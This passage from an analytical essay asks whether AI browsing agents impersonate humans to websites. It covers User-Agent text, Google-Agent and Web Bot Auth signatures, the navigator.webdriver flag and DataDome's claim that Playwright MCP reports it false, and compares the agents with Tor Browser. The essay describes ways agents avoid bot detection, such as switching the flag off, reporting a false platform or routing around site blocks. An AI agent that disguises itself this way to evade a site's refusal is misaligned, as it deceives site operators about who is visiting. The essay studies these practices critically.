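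The macOS version is a harder case, because browser makers publicly announced that they would freeze the version their browsers report, but people kept relying on it. otsukare.info records that a security check from Duo, a login-protection service, failed because a browser reported macOS 10.15.6 when the latest release was 10.15.7. On WebKit Bugzilla, the public bug tracker for Apple's browser engine, a user complained in October 2024 that his statistics showed all Safari visits as coming from macOS 10.15, and asked for a fix. A month later, a developer wrote that the freeze had left the public with almost no figures on which versions of macOS people use. The user had apparently believed the number, or at least expected it to be right, whereas the developer knew it was meaningless and only lacked the information.

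The defence runs into a contradiction with "Chrome". Vivaldi changed its user-agent text because sites acted on what they found there, and the change would have achieved nothing if every site had discounted the name. A program searching for the word "Chrome" holds no beliefs, so arguably nobody has deceived it, and for many sites that may settle the matter. But people read the resulting statistics. Ctrl.blog's *How to detect Brave despite it not having a unique User-Agent* describes a publisher who might earn money through Brave's payment scheme but finds no Brave users in the site's logs. The publisher could wrongly conclude that the site has none and miss out on that income.

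A narrower version of the defence survives. In Vivaldi's old text, "Chrome/79" meant that the browser worked like Chrome 79, and "Vivaldi" at the end gave its actual name, so nobody who knew the custom was misled. The current text omits "Vivaldi" and is identical to Google Chrome's, so a reader will naturally take the browser for Google Chrome. Custom is a weaker excuse for omitting a browser's own name than for borrowing another's. Even so, an operator who knows about Brave and Vivaldi should by now read "Chrome" alone as "Chrome or something closely related to it".

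### An extension, an AI browser and a hosted browser

In the woman's flight booking, the stated name is true. The extension controls Google Chrome, and Chrome sends its usual text. If she had installed the extension in Vivaldi, the product name would be false, but Vivaldi would be responsible for that, and the name would be just as false when she did the clicking herself.

However, an extension could make Chrome send a different name. According to Chromium's *User-Agent*, the browser's developer tools can override the user-agent text, and the extensions from Anthropic and OpenAI work through Chrome's debugger, which is part of those tools. The two companies' user guides contain no mention of this, and a site operator could check by logging a visit made by hand and one made by the agent, then comparing the names.

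ChatGPT Atlas was not Chrome, so when it sent Chrome's user-agent string, it named the wrong product. OpenAI could give the same excuse as Vivaldi, that pages had to work. It may not even have had to change any code to send that string. MDN's *User Agent*, a reference for web developers, gives one format for Chrome and other browsers built on its engine, so a company that uses Chromium's code and leaves the header alone will send the word "Chrome".

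The brand list is harder for OpenAI to defend, because HUMAN Security found that Atlas and Comet both listed "Google Chrome". Brave lists its own name, and an unmodified build of Chromium lists "Chromium", so the makers of Atlas and Comet probably had to add Google's name themselves. They may have done it for compatibility, since sites can search a brand list as carelessly as they search the older header. Even so, the entry was a false statement about the product, in a field designed to be free of names kept for compatibility. Amazon has made Comet's use of Chrome's name part of a lawsuit against Perplexity, but a false product name doesn't by itself amount to a claim that the visitor is human.

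Willison found that OpenAI's hosted agent reported a Mac in its User-Agent header but Linux in its client hints, which gave the browser's brand as Chromium. He was using Firefox that day, so the agent hadn't copied the User-Agent text from his browser. Chromium on a Linux desktop normally reports Linux in both places. Somebody had almost certainly set the Mac text by hand and left the client hints unchanged, although according to Chromium's documentation, developers should change the two together.

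The signature on the same request is evidence against any intent to pose as a human. Willison identified the signature headers from a single log entry, and any other operator could have done so. Few sites could read the signature in 2025, though, while nearly all could read the word "Macintosh". For a site that never checked, the effect was much the same as if OpenAI had signed nothing. The false platform looks like an error that OpenAI should have corrected.

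### Agents that name themselves

Google puts the agent's name in the header that sites already read. *Google’s releasing Google-Agent* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Google added Google-Agent to its documentation on 20 March 2026. Three days later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026) quoted the company as planning to introduce it "over the next few weeks". The header keeps the names Mozilla, AppleWebKit, Chrome and Safari, so sites that look for "Chrome" still find it, and adds "Google-Agent" in brackets with the address of a page that explains it.

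The mobile version of the text describes the device as a Nexus 5X, a phone from 2015, running Android 6.0.1. This description is false, but it is unlikely to deceive anyone, because the sender's name appears right beside it and Google uses that name only for agents hosted on its own infrastructure.

Google-Agent also weakens the argument that developers must leave out an agent's name for compatibility, because an agent can send all the words that sites look for along with its own name. Including the name lets sites recognise and block the agent, but that is a separate issue from whether pages display correctly. An agent that gives its name may still ignore a site's instructions. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Google-Agent* shows the line a site would put in robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors, to turn the agent away. But according to Google's documentation, fetchers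 of this type generally ignore that file because a user requested the page.

| Visitor | Name in the User-Agent header | Is the product name true? | Does the request identify the agent's operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension in Google Chrome | Chrome | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | Chrome | No | Not in the text Willison logged |
| OpenAI's hosted agent, August 2025 | Chrome | Loosely: it ran Chromium | Yes, by signature |
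| Google's hosted agent | Chrome and Google-Agent | Yes, as to the agent | Yes, in the same header |

However, anyone can copy the word "Google-Agent" into a header. Sites can check the name against the network addresses Google publishes for its agents, but address lists are clumsy. Web Bot Auth is meant to replace them with signatures. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the current draft in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. They call the User-Agent header "overloaded" because an agent may need to present itself as Chromium to get working pages, even when sites are meant to be able to tell its traffic apart.

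An agent's operator creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign chosen parts of the message, then attaches the signature, a list of the signed parts and the address of the public key. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature for a new request, although someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to resend it until the signature expires.

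In Willison's capture, the signature was valid for an hour and covered the site's name, the page's path, the type of request and the address of OpenAI's keys. It did not cover the User-Agent header, so it confirmed that the visit came from OpenAI but not the header's claim that the visitor was using a Mac.

A valid signature proves only that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major stress that the signature doesn't show whether the agent is harmless or has permission to do what it is doing. The protocol doesn't authenticate human users, and signing is optional, so a site can't conclude that an unsigned visitor is a person. They describe the system as one for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, so it doesn't cover the dishonest visitors a worried airline would most like to identify.

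Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, so the proposal has serious backing, but this version lapses in March 2027 unless the group renews or replaces it. Google signs only some of its agents' requests, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. It advises sites to keep checking network addresses and User-Agent text, which it calls the de facto standard.

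### What local agents send after Atlas

OpenAI gave Atlas users about thirty days to move to its desktop app or Chrome extension before the browser's scheduled end on 9 August 2026. Users who switched to the extension could no longer be accused of using a false product name, since the extension runs in Chrome, but the airline knew no more than before about whether an agent was browsing.

The desktop app needs a separate check because OpenAI's notice doesn't give the User-Agent text of the app's built-in browser. If that browser sends Chrome's text without adding a name, it is in the same position as Atlas was. Logging a single request would show what it sends, but the check would have to be repeated after major updates because OpenAI can change the text at any time.

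The name Google's agent gives a website depends on where its browser runs. When the agent works in the user's own Chrome, the product name is true, and the user-agent string should be Chrome's usual one because Google reserves the Google-Agent name for hosted agents. Gemini Spark may therefore identify itself to the airline when it uses a remote browser, but not when it runs the same errand from the user's laptop.

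Local agents could name themselves as well. An extension that can override Chrome's User-Agent header could add a word to the end, much as Vivaldi once did. Chromium's documentation warns that servers may reject an unfamiliar format, that the client hints have to match, and that overriding the header for every type of request is difficult. Signing requests would be harder still, because a private key shipped to every customer's laptop wouldn't stay private for long. The developer would need to give each device its own key or sign requests from a server. These difficulties help explain why an extension leaves the header alone, although it could still identify the agent.

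## Checking the flags that mark an automated browser

The User-Agent header in the woman's flight booking names the right browser but doesn't identify who or what is operating it. Page scripts can also read the property navigator.webdriver, which is either true or false, and "true" means that software controls the browser. When the agent books the flight through an extension, the airline will most likely read "false". Whether that value is inaccurate depends on what the property covers.

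### What the standard requires

WebDriver lets one program control a browser from outside. Developers mostly use it to test websites by having a program click through them. *WebDriver* (2018), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines the commands for doing this and a property called navigator.webdriver. When a program starts a session with the New Session command, the browser sets an internal "webdriver-active flag" to true. It sets the flag back to false when the session closes. Scripts on a page can read the flag's current value through navigator.webdriver.

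*How Browser Vendors Are Quietly Making Automation Harder to Detect*, by DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, describes "a clear requirement" that browsers controlled by automation tools declare it. MDN's reference page *Navigator* describes the flag more mildly, as a standard way for "co-operating user agents" (browsers, in effect) to inform a page that they are automated.

DataDome is right about browsers in a WebDriver session. W3C doesn't mark the standard's passage on the flag as only explanatory, so a browser that reported false during a session would violate the standard. Andreas Tolfsen, an author of the standard who also built the flag into Firefox, wrote in January 2017 that automated browsers "are required" to set it.

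But the requirement applies to browser makers who want to conform to a voluntary standard. It doesn't bind an agent's developer or user, and nobody has to operate a browser through WebDriver. An extension doesn't open a WebDriver session, so it doesn't trigger the flag.

A site operator could reply by citing a broader sentence in the same standard, under which the flag is true "when the user agent is under remote control". A model in a data centre that directs Chrome on a laptop is controlling it remotely in the everyday sense. W3C doesn't define the phrase, but it introduces WebDriver as "a remote control interface", which suggests that it meant control through WebDriver. Botalov raised the question about an early draft of the standard, in *When should Webdriver be considered active?*.

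At least one Mozilla developer reads the rule narrowly. In the long-running bug report *navigator.webdriver active flag has to be bound to the WebDriver*, whimboo objected that Firefox didn't tie the value to a session, and wrote that without a session it has to be false. On that reading, the standard requires a browser under an extension's control to report false.

W3C's WebDriver specification doesn't assume that visitors are honest. Directly after defining the property, it calls it "complementary to the Evil Bit", a reference to a 2003 April Fools' document that proposed that senders of malicious network traffic label it as malicious. So "duty" is a fair word for what a conforming browser must do in a session, but a website can count only on "cooperation".

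### What its designers wanted it for

W3C (2017) wrote in a January draft that the property lets websites recognise WebDriver and can help against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with requests. The final standard omits that sentence and gives no purpose for the property, and discussions between the two versions suggest why.

In May 2017, Sergey Shekyan proposed adding the property to Chrome. He wrote in *Intent to Implement & Ship* (2017) that sites were inferring automation from obscure clues, and that a "co-operating user agent" should have a standard way to inform them. Mike West, a Google engineer, doubted that this would stop denial-of-service attacks and compared the property to the evil bit, since attackers could remove it from their browsers. Shekyan answered that examining every visitor for signs of automation takes a lot of resources, and that a site could skip the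 examination when a browser identified itself as automated. When another participant objected that the property would give sites a false sense of assurance, Shekyan wrote: "This is not a protection from anything." A few days later, Philip Jägenstedt doubted that the property would spare sites much work, because so few of their visitors would be using a cooperating automated browser.

Mozilla's proposal followed in February 2018 and had a different aim. In *Intent to implement and ship navigator.webdriver*, Tolfsen (2018) wanted a page to be able to run different code "when under test". For example, a page that normally uses random numbers could use a fixed sequence so that the test gives the same result each time. Another developer, Martin Thomson, warned that a page could then pass its tests and still fail for real users. Tolfsen also wrote that he had not designed the property to block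 bots, and in the note accompanying the code, *Add navigator.webdriver attribute* (2018), he stressed that it was not a foolproof way to detect them.

However, the Firefox feature began with the kind of request that Tolfsen disclaimed. In *Add NavigatorAutomationInformation WebIDL interface and expose it when Marionette is active*, automatedtester wanted sites to be able to "figure out if a bot is visiting them" in case they felt the need to block certain features. The people who worked on the property therefore disagreed about whether it exists for the benefit of site operators, and DataDome didn't invent that idea.

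They came much closer to agreeing on how much "false" proves. A participant in the Chromium thread hoped that sites would still run their other checks when they read "false", and Tolfsen pointed out that anyone can compile a browser that reports whatever they like. An airline that reads "true" has good evidence of automation, but if it reads "false" and concludes that a person is present, it is using the property to show something its advocates never claimed it could.

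### A header that would have announced automation

Four months before his Chrome proposal, Shekyan posted a stronger one, *Proposal to advertise UA automation* (2017), on the forum of the WICG, a group that develops ideas for web standards. It suggested that automation tools attach a header to each request that opens a page. A site would then know about the automation before it sent anything, whereas a script can read navigator.webdriver only after the page has arrived. The site's operator could leave out the advertisements, direct the visitor to an interface meant for programs, or treat it as having failed a CAPTCHA.

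A participant named Garbee objected that people would send the header from ordinary browsers to avoid advertisements. He added that some headless browsers might serve as accessibility tools, and a site that redirected these to a programming interface would then fail the people who depend on them. Another participant asked what would prevent operators from removing the header. Tolfsen thought it heavy-handed to add a header to every request when navigator.webdriver was already in the draft standard, and he didn't want to give sites another way to block particular browsers.

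Mark Nottingham, who had earlier proposed the HTTP standard's wording on borrowed browser names, raised a problem with caches, which store copies of pages and serve them to later visitors. Unless sites marked every response, a cache could give a person the page meant for a bot. He also wondered how many headless browsers would send the header, because their operators usually want the page an ordinary browser gets.

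Nottingham's last point applies to browsing agents too. The woman wants her agent to see the fares she would see, and a developer can leave out a label for that reason without caring what the airline believes about its visitor. A voluntary label will therefore often be missing when it would affect how the site responds. Signed requests now serve part of the header's purpose for some hosted agents.

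### When Chrome raises the flag

According to MDN, Chrome sets `navigator.webdriver` to true when it is started with the automation switch, the headless switch, or one particular remote-debugging setting. Firefox sets it to true when Marionette, its remote-control component, is on. whimboo extended this to Remote Agent, a second remote-control component, in *Set "navigator.webdriver" property to true when Remote Agent is enabled*.

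Chrome therefore sets the value according to how the browser started, regardless of who is clicking. If a test framework (software that starts and operates browsers for testing) launches Chrome and a person then takes over the mouse to get past a login page, the value stays true while she clicks. It stays false if she starts Chrome herself and an extension then takes over.

A site can also identify a headless browser by its headers. Castle's *how to detect headless chrome bots instrumented with playwright*, from another bot-detection company, explains that headless Chrome puts "HeadlessChrome" in both its brand list and its User-Agent header. A site can detect this from the first request, although Castle adds that bot operators often change the headers before anything else.

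Headless Chrome used to differ from ordinary Chrome in many smaller ways, because Google had built it as a separate, simpler browser. In 2023 Google introduced a new headless mode that runs the same code as ordinary Chrome. This mode has many of the features whose absence had let page scripts recognise headless browsers, but it still sends the word in the header, as several agents did in the tests by Kang and colleagues.

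If the makers' defaults apply, the airline should receive the following for the same booking.

| What operates Chrome | navigator.webdriver | Name in the User-Agent header |
|---|---|---|
| The woman, by hand | false | Chrome |
| An extension in her Chrome | false | Chrome |
| A test framework that starts Chrome in automation mode, with a window | true | Chrome |
| A program that runs headless Chrome | true | HeadlessChrome |

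The value for the extension is inferred from MDN's description of Chrome rather than measured. A site operator could check it by having a page display it while the agent works.

Browser makers also warn the person at the screen, though these warnings don't reach the airline. *Add an infobar if a session is being controlled* (samuong, 2017) added a notice bar that Chrome shows when someone starts it in automation mode. Firefox turns its address bar orange under Marionette, its automation protocol. W3C recommends a visible sign of this kind.

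### A flag never raised and a flag switched off

The woman and her extension look the same to the airline in that table. Long before AI companies sold such extensions, Shekyan's *Synthetic user events dispatched from isolated worlds* (2019) proposed closing this gap by having clicks and other events generated by an extension also set the flag to true. He and his colleagues built a trial version for Chrome. They acknowledged that the standard would support this only if interpreted "generously", and that an extension could still avoid setting the flag by inserting its own script into the page.

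Shekyan later said he wanted the flag to cover any input that didn't come from a device such as a mouse or keyboard. That would include input from today's AI extensions. It would probably also include input from a password manager that presses the sign-in button for its user, and sites would then see a person as a bot. The only other participant first suggested taking the proposal to Mozilla or Chrome, then suggested raising it with the people who maintain the WebDriver standard, and the archived discussion ends there.

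When an agent works through an extension in ordinary Chrome, Chrome's rule doesn't turn the flag on, and nobody has switched it off. The value "false" is accurate because the flag indicates only whether the browser started in one of the modes that Chrome counts as automation. The airline doesn't learn about the agent, but it hasn't received a false statement, so this is non-disclosure.

Now suppose the agent's developer starts Chrome through a test framework, so that Chrome would report true, and then makes it report false. The airline reads the same value as before, but now the value contradicts Chrome's own rule because the developer changed it. If he changed it to pass the browser off as one that a person operates, this is impersonation. It is also more serious than the leftover word "Safari" in Chrome's header, because it concerns what the airline wants to know.

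Switching the flag off can be innocent. Thomson warned about pages that behave differently under test, so a developer testing his own website may hide the test to see what customers see. He deceives nobody, because the site is his. On other people's sites, the usual reason is to avoid being blocked, which is less respectable. Within an hour of Shekyan's proposal for Chrome, a participant asked for a way to set the flag to false, explaining that some websites block automated visitors when it is true.

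The distinction also doesn't mean that every extension is honest. A developer might build one because it never sets the flag, not because they want access to the user's logins or open tabs. Every value the airline receives would be accurate, but the visit would mislead the airline in the same way that Tom's call misleads the shop that refuses to serve the architect.

### DataDome's claims about Playwright and V8

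DataDome argues that the makers of browser software have started to remove these signals themselves. Its main example is Microsoft's test framework Playwright, which has one component for ordinary tests and another, Playwright MCP, that lets AI agents control a browser. DataDome reports that since version 1.53.0, released in June 2025, navigator.webdriver has been true in the testing component and false in Playwright MCP. It reproduces code from Playwright MCP that it says disables the property, and says the change wasn't in the release notes.

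DataDome has a commercial interest in this claim. In its article, the company tells customers that protection based on browser signals is becoming less effective, assures them that its own product is hardly affected, and ends by offering a demonstration. Still, the claim is specific and Playwright's code is public, so other developers could easily expose an invented result. Microsoft has not confirmed the claim, and anyone who wants to rely on it should run both kinds of session and compare the values.

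They should also read the code to see what produces the value. If Playwright has only stopped starting Chrome in automation mode for AI agents, Chrome is following its normal rule when it reports false. If Playwright instructs Chrome to withhold a value that would otherwise be true, Playwright is switching the flag off. DataDome describes the second case, but its wording is broader than its test. It refers to any AI agent that drives Playwright, whereas the sessions it shows used Playwright MCP, and an agent can also write and run an ordinary Playwright script.

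It is also unclear whether the change breaks the rule DataDome cites. DataDome says Playwright controls Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface behind Chrome's debugger, and not through WebDriver. Read narrowly, the standard imposes no obligation in that case because there is no WebDriver session. But Chrome reports true whenever someone starts it in automation mode, whichever protocol they use, and site operators have had years to get used to that. A framework that changed the value only for AI agents would remove a signal that site operators had reason to expect.

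DataDome's other example concerns V8, the engine that runs page scripts in Chrome and Edge. A page script could create an error object containing a small function that runs whenever something reads a certain part of the object. If a program had connected through the DevTools Protocol and requested reports on running scripts, V8 would read the object to prepare a preview for it. That would run the function, and the page could detect that a program was connected. DataDome says that two patches in May 2025 stopped V8 from triggering such functions, and that the developer who wrote them described them as a security improvement and named this kind of detection among the misuses they addressed.

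This claim also rests on DataDome's account, but even if that account is entirely accurate, the patches don't deceive anyone. The detection method relied on a side effect of debugging, which a person could also trigger by opening Chrome's developer tools to inspect a page. The patches removed that side effect from V8 without sending a false value in its place. Losing this method may matter in the woman's case, because AI extensions also work through Chrome's debugger. The method might have detected some of them, which navigator.webdriver can't do.

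### When the maker changes the default

The fact that nobody altered the browser counts less in the agent's favour if the browser's maker can change what an unaltered browser sends. Google has already done so with the navigator.webdriver property. Until 2021, the property had no value in a Chrome that nobody had started for automation. Since Chrome 89, it has reported false in that case, to match the standard and other browsers, according to an April 2021 notice from Chromium.

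An extension that sent no value in Chrome 88 therefore sent "false" in Chrome 89, although its developer had changed nothing. Google's update didn't make those visits deceptive, because "false" never meant that a person was present. Jägenstedt had argued in 2017 for leaving the property out of browsers that weren't automated, so that sites couldn't come to depend on it. His version would have made the present question easier, since an extension in Chrome would have sent the airline no value.

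Google's change affected everyone and gave agents no advantage. The change that DataDome attributes to Playwright would be different. A developer who used Playwright MCP and installed the update without changing any settings would have begun sending false instead of true, which previously would have required a deliberate step. He could still say truthfully that he uses the software as Microsoft supplies it, but this would now show only that he hadn't chosen to hide the agent, not that nobody had. Like Tom, who may know nothing of the architect's quarrel with the shop, he could be innocent until he found out, and a judge would have to ask Microsoft why it changed the value.

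Browser makers aren't neutral in this. Google offers an agent inside Chrome, and DataDome points out that Microsoft's Copilot agents also browse for users. These agents may be able to do more if websites don't recognise them, so using a browser maker's default as the baseline needs separate justification.

W3C could remove some of the uncertainty by stating whether "remote control" includes an AI model that works through an extension. DataDome complains that the standard hasn't kept up with such agents. W3C can still change it, having published a new working draft of WebDriver's second version on 20 October 2025 (W3C, 2025). If the definition included these agents, Chrome would have to report "true" while the woman's agent booked her flight, and the airline could then learn something about who was clicking when a conforming browser reported "false".

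## Comparing the agent with a Tor user

A developer accused of building an agent that impersonates a human can point to Tor Browser. It is designed to send websites false details about its users' computers, yet people seldom accuse those users of impersonating anyone. The woman's agent uses ordinary Chrome and adds no false details of its own. If Tor users aren't impersonating anyone, it seems to follow that the agent isn't either.

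Tor is a network that hides where web traffic comes from. It sends each connection through three volunteer-run computers called relays. Pingle and Roos explain in *Measuring accessibility of popular websites while using Tor* that each relay knows only where the data arrived from and where to send it next. The website sees the address of the last relay, called the exit relay, instead of the user's. But an unusual screen size or set of fonts could still single the user out, so the Tor Project, which develops the software, also offers a browser designed to make its users look alike.

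### How Tor Browser makes its users look alike

*The Design and Implementation of Tor Browser* (Perry, Clark and colleagues, 2024) states the goal as unlinkability. No third party should be able to connect what a user does on one site with what she does on another, whether through cookies or her browser fingerprint.

Tor Browser is a modified version of Firefox. According to the Tor Project's *How Tor Browser protects you against browser fingerprinting*, the browser opens each window so that the page area is a multiple of 200 by 100 pixels. If the user resizes the window, it adds margins to keep the page at one of a few standard sizes. It also limits which fonts a page can detect and which languages the browser can request.

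According to an older Tor Project design document, every user's browser in version 7.0.11 reported a UTC time zone, one processor core and a US English keyboard. It also rounded the timing of key presses to 100 milliseconds, which makes it harder to recognise people by how they type. The corresponding section of the 2024 draft is still to be rewritten, so some of these values may differ in current releases.

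Tor Browser has changed how it reports the user's operating system. The older document aimed for every user's headers to name a popular version of Windows, although page scripts could still read the real system. In September 2024 the Tor Project's *changes in user-agent spoofing in the Tor Browser 14.0 series* announced a setting to turn this disguise off, because the mismatch was breaking websites. The forum thread *Tor Browser* quotes the developers' explanation that bot-detection scripts seemed to be the cause, and that the disguise gave users only a "negligible" benefit. The Tor Project later changed the code to turn the disguise off by default.

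Tor Browser now reports the true operating system family on Windows, macOS and Android, with a standard version number. It reports every other system as Linux, even if it isn't. Users can't choose which system it reports, because that would make them easier to tell apart.

If the woman opened Tor Browser on her up-to-date MacBook in Boston, a site could receive the information in the table below. The rows on time zone, processor and keyboard describe Tor Browser 7.0.11.

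| Detail | What the site receives | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | OS X 10.15 | The family is, the version isn't |
| Time zone | UTC | No |
| Screen size | The size of the page area | No, her screen is larger |
| Fonts | A restricted set | True of the fonts a page can use, but not of all those installed |
| Processor cores | One | No |
| Keyboard | US English | Yes, but a French user's browser would report the same |

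The page area really is the size that the browser reports, but the uniform time zone and processor values are false. The older document discusses giving each user random values instead, but the developers preferred uniform ones, partly because a determined tracker could average out the randomness.

### Counting the users who look the same

An anonymity set is a group of users whom a site can't tell apart. Researchers use bits to measure how much a detail about a user shrinks this group. If a fraction *p* of users share the detail, learning it gives the site log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. Each bit halves the group, so *b* bits divide its size by 2ᵇ.

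*Do You See What I See?* (Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, 2016) put Tor's users at over 2 million a day. The older design document estimates that the operating system reveals around 2 bits of identifying information, which would leave about 500,000 of those users in the same set. Ten bits would leave about 2,000, and 21 bits would leave roughly one.

These figures are averages, and a rare value can reveal more than the average. If only one user in 32 had Linux, learning that somebody uses it would give a site 5 bits, leaving 62,500 people. The entropy of a detail is the average number of bits its values give, weighted by how common each value is. Entropies also can't just be added up, because details can be related. A site that knows a visitor has an Apple graphics chip learns little more from knowing that the computer is a Mac.

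Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the first large measurement in 2010. He collected fingerprints from 470,161 browsers and found that 83.6% to 94.2% were unique, depending on whether Flash or Java was available. In 2018 Gómez-Boix and colleagues collected more than 2 million fingerprints on a French news site, and only 33.6% were unique. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis and colleagues, 2024) summarises both studies and notes that Eckersley's visitors came largely from technology websites. A French news site's readers also tend to share a time zone.

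Berke and colleagues made a newer measurement in December 2023, with 8,400 paid participants in the United States. When they combined 13 details, 60.2% of the participants had a unique fingerprint. On average, the User-Agent text carried 4.6 bits, the time zone 2.1, and the name of the graphics hardware 6.8. The 13 separate figures add up to about 33 bits, but the combined fingerprint carried 12.1.

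Overlap between the details explains part of this gap. Sample size explains another part, because a study of 8,400 people can't measure more than log₂(8,400), or about 13 bits. With more participants, some of the unique fingerprints would have a match, so the result doesn't show that 60% of all Americans have a unique browser. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, warns that it is unclear how well such findings apply to other populations, and reports that 80% of fingerprints change within ten days.

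Still, the airline can probably use the fingerprint of the woman's Chrome to tell her laptop from a few thousand others, and her login identifies her anyway. Her agent has the same fingerprint, so the two form an anonymity set, but one member is a program and both act for the same customer.

### False values without impersonation

The comparison with Tor most helps the agent's developer when it focuses on what each browser reports about the computer. Tor Browser deliberately sends a false time zone to withhold information a site might want, and its makers explain publicly how they do it. Hardly anybody regards this as posing as someone else. The agent in the woman's Chrome hasn't changed any of the values the browser reports, so it would be odd to condemn the agent while excusing Tor Browser.

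Complaints about Tor support the claim that few people object to the false values. *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking* (Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2017) sorts 8,370 emails that exit operators received about matters other than copyright. Most complained about network attacks, attempts to break into accounts, automated scanning and spam. No category covers false browser details, though the senders may not have noticed them.

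The comparison does establish that a false value isn't enough for impersonation. Tor Browser reports UTC so that the airline can't use the woman's time zone, not to make it think she is in Iceland. On most definitions this isn't deception, because Tor's designers want to keep information from the site rather than give it a false belief.

Tor's designers also don't need the site to mistake Tor Browser for anything else. Their older document says "We make no effort to mimic any other major browser vendor" and that most of the defences make Tor Browser easier to distinguish from normal Firefox. Wearing a carnival mask likewise isn't impersonation, as long as everyone can see that it's a mask.

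### Hiding a person and hiding a kind of visitor

Site operators can usually tell when a visitor is using Tor. The Tor Project's *How to block or restrict Tor users from accessing your service* offers them a list of exit relays. They can also look up a single address, and the Tor Project's *Changes to the Tor Exit List Service* (2020) describes the standard answer they receive if it belongs to an exit relay. Khattak and colleagues note that a relay's listed address sometimes differs from the one it uses for outgoing traffic, which leaves gaps in this method. The Tor Project therefore tests relays to find the addresses they actually use.

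Tor is open about its exits partly for a practical reason. Its software needs a public directory of relays to build connections, so keeping the exits secret would be difficult. Some supporters also dislike the lists. *Tor blacklists* (grarpamp, 2017), a message to a Tor mailing list, called publishing them with instructions for blocking "tactically counterproductive". Still, a site can find out that a visitor is using Tor, but not which Tor user it is.

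The agent in the woman's Chrome is in the opposite position.

| Visitor | Can the site tell what kind of visitor it is? | Can it tell which person is involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in Tor Browser, signed out | Usually, from the exit address | No |
| The woman in her own Chrome, signed in | It assumes a person, correctly | Yes |
| Her agent in the same Chrome | It assumes a person, wrongly | Yes, from her account |
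| OpenAI's hosted agent, signed out | Yes, if it checks the signature | Not from the signature |

A defender of agents could object, correctly, that Tor also hides the difference between people and programs. Cloudflare's *The Trouble with Tor* describes the company's basic problem as telling automated malicious traffic from legitimate human users, and says the company often gives a CAPTCHA to visitors from exits with a poor reputation. But Cloudflare can do this because it knows it can't tell which visitors are human. A connection from a Tor exit makes it clear that information is being withheld, much as "my lips are sealed" does in Grice's example, whereas a signed-in Chrome browser gives the airline no particular reason to ask whether the user is human.

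Tor and the agent also protect different interests. Tor protects the user from websites, advertisers and anyone else who wants to connect her visits. The woman using the agent in Chrome is signed in, so when the agent doesn't identify itself, it conceals only that she has delegated the clicking. This may benefit her, if the airline would treat her worse for using an agent, and it benefits the developer, whose product is blocked less often. She also loses some privacy, because the developer receives information about the pages she visits that it would not have received if she had booked by hand.

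None of this makes it wrong in itself to hide what kind of visitor one is, and Tor sometimes does this. Some governments block connections into the Tor network. Khattak and colleagues explain that Tor responds with unlisted entry relays and with software that disguises its traffic so that a censor can't recognise it. Few people who value Tor would say this wrongs the censor.

A censor blocks a user from a website that would willingly serve her, whereas an airline that turns away agents is itself refusing to deal with them. Tor disguises the user's connection into its network but leaves the exit addresses as visible as before. A closer match for an evasive agent would be a Tor user who, after a site blocks her, routes her traffic from the exit through a rented home connection so that the site will take her for an ordinary customer. She would be doing what the architect did when she had Tom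 phone the shop. An agent that happens to run in its user's Chrome, on a site that has never refused agents, is not evading a refusal in this way.

### How sites treat Tor users

Sites can recognise Tor, so they can refuse everyone who uses it, and many do. The Tor Project's *Who's blocking Tor users?* (2015) compared simultaneous downloads with and without Tor and found that sites blocked about 7% of the Tor requests. Craigslist and Yelp blocked Tor almost completely, probably by using the list of exits.

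Khattak and colleagues requested the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through Tor's exits and found that at least 3.67% blocked the requests. They also scanned the wider internet and estimated that at least 1.3 million addresses refused connections from Tor that they would otherwise accept. A year later, Singh and colleagues found discrimination against Tor users, including CAPTCHAs and outright blocks, in about 20% of front-page loads across 500 popular sites. Their crawler encountered even more discrimination when it tried to search or log in. They argued that the earlier study underestimated the rate because it used a headless crawler.

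Pingle and Roos, in a student project at Delft around 2021, found that at least 25.8% of the top 1,000 sites discriminated against Tor on their home pages, and 31.7% did when three other pages per site were included. They counted a site only if it discriminated against all four exits they used. Among shopping and finance sites, the share was 40%. They present their result as an increase since 2017, but Singh and colleagues counted page loads and used many more exits, so the figures aren't really comparable. It is safer to conclude that a sizeable minority of popular sites treated Tor users worse than other visitors.

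Newer evidence gives examples of problems but doesn't show how often they occur. According to Lantern's summary of a 2026 study, people who used Tor Browser for a month submitted 119 problem reports. In 61% of the reports the user couldn't reach a page or other resource, and 18% mentioned CAPTCHAs. Several sites returned an error to Tor Browser but loaded normally in Firefox.

Sites sometimes block Tor users unintentionally. Khattak and colleagues distinguish deliberate blocking from what they call fate-sharing, in which an automatic system blocks an exit relay because of one abusive user and so also blocks everyone else using it. Singh and colleagues found 88% of Tor's relays on at least one commercial blacklist, although only 7% of the blacklists seemed to add exits as a policy. They say that each Tor user shares a reputation with all the others in return for anonymity.

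Abuse from Tor is real, though companies disagree about how much there is. Singh and colleagues cite Cloudflare's claim that 94% of requests from Tor were malicious, and a reply on the Tor Project's blog questioning whether Cloudflare had counted as malicious all traffic from any exit that had ever sent abusive traffic. They also cite a finding by Akamai, another company that carries web traffic, that a request from Tor was 30 times more likely to be an attack but that Tor users were just as likely as others to buy something. A shop that blocks all Tor users therefore loses real customers.

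Whether sites *may* refuse a whole class of visitors is a separate question. The Tor Project tries to talk site operators out of it but gives them the list "if you really want to do this", so in practice it leaves the decision to them. That seems right for a shop or an airline, which can generally choose its sales channels, but a tax office that people have to use would need a better reason. In one complaint that Singh and colleagues collected, the travel company Expedia objected to excessive searches of its websites and asked exit operators to stop connecting to them. An airline could have the same worry about agents that compare fares all day.

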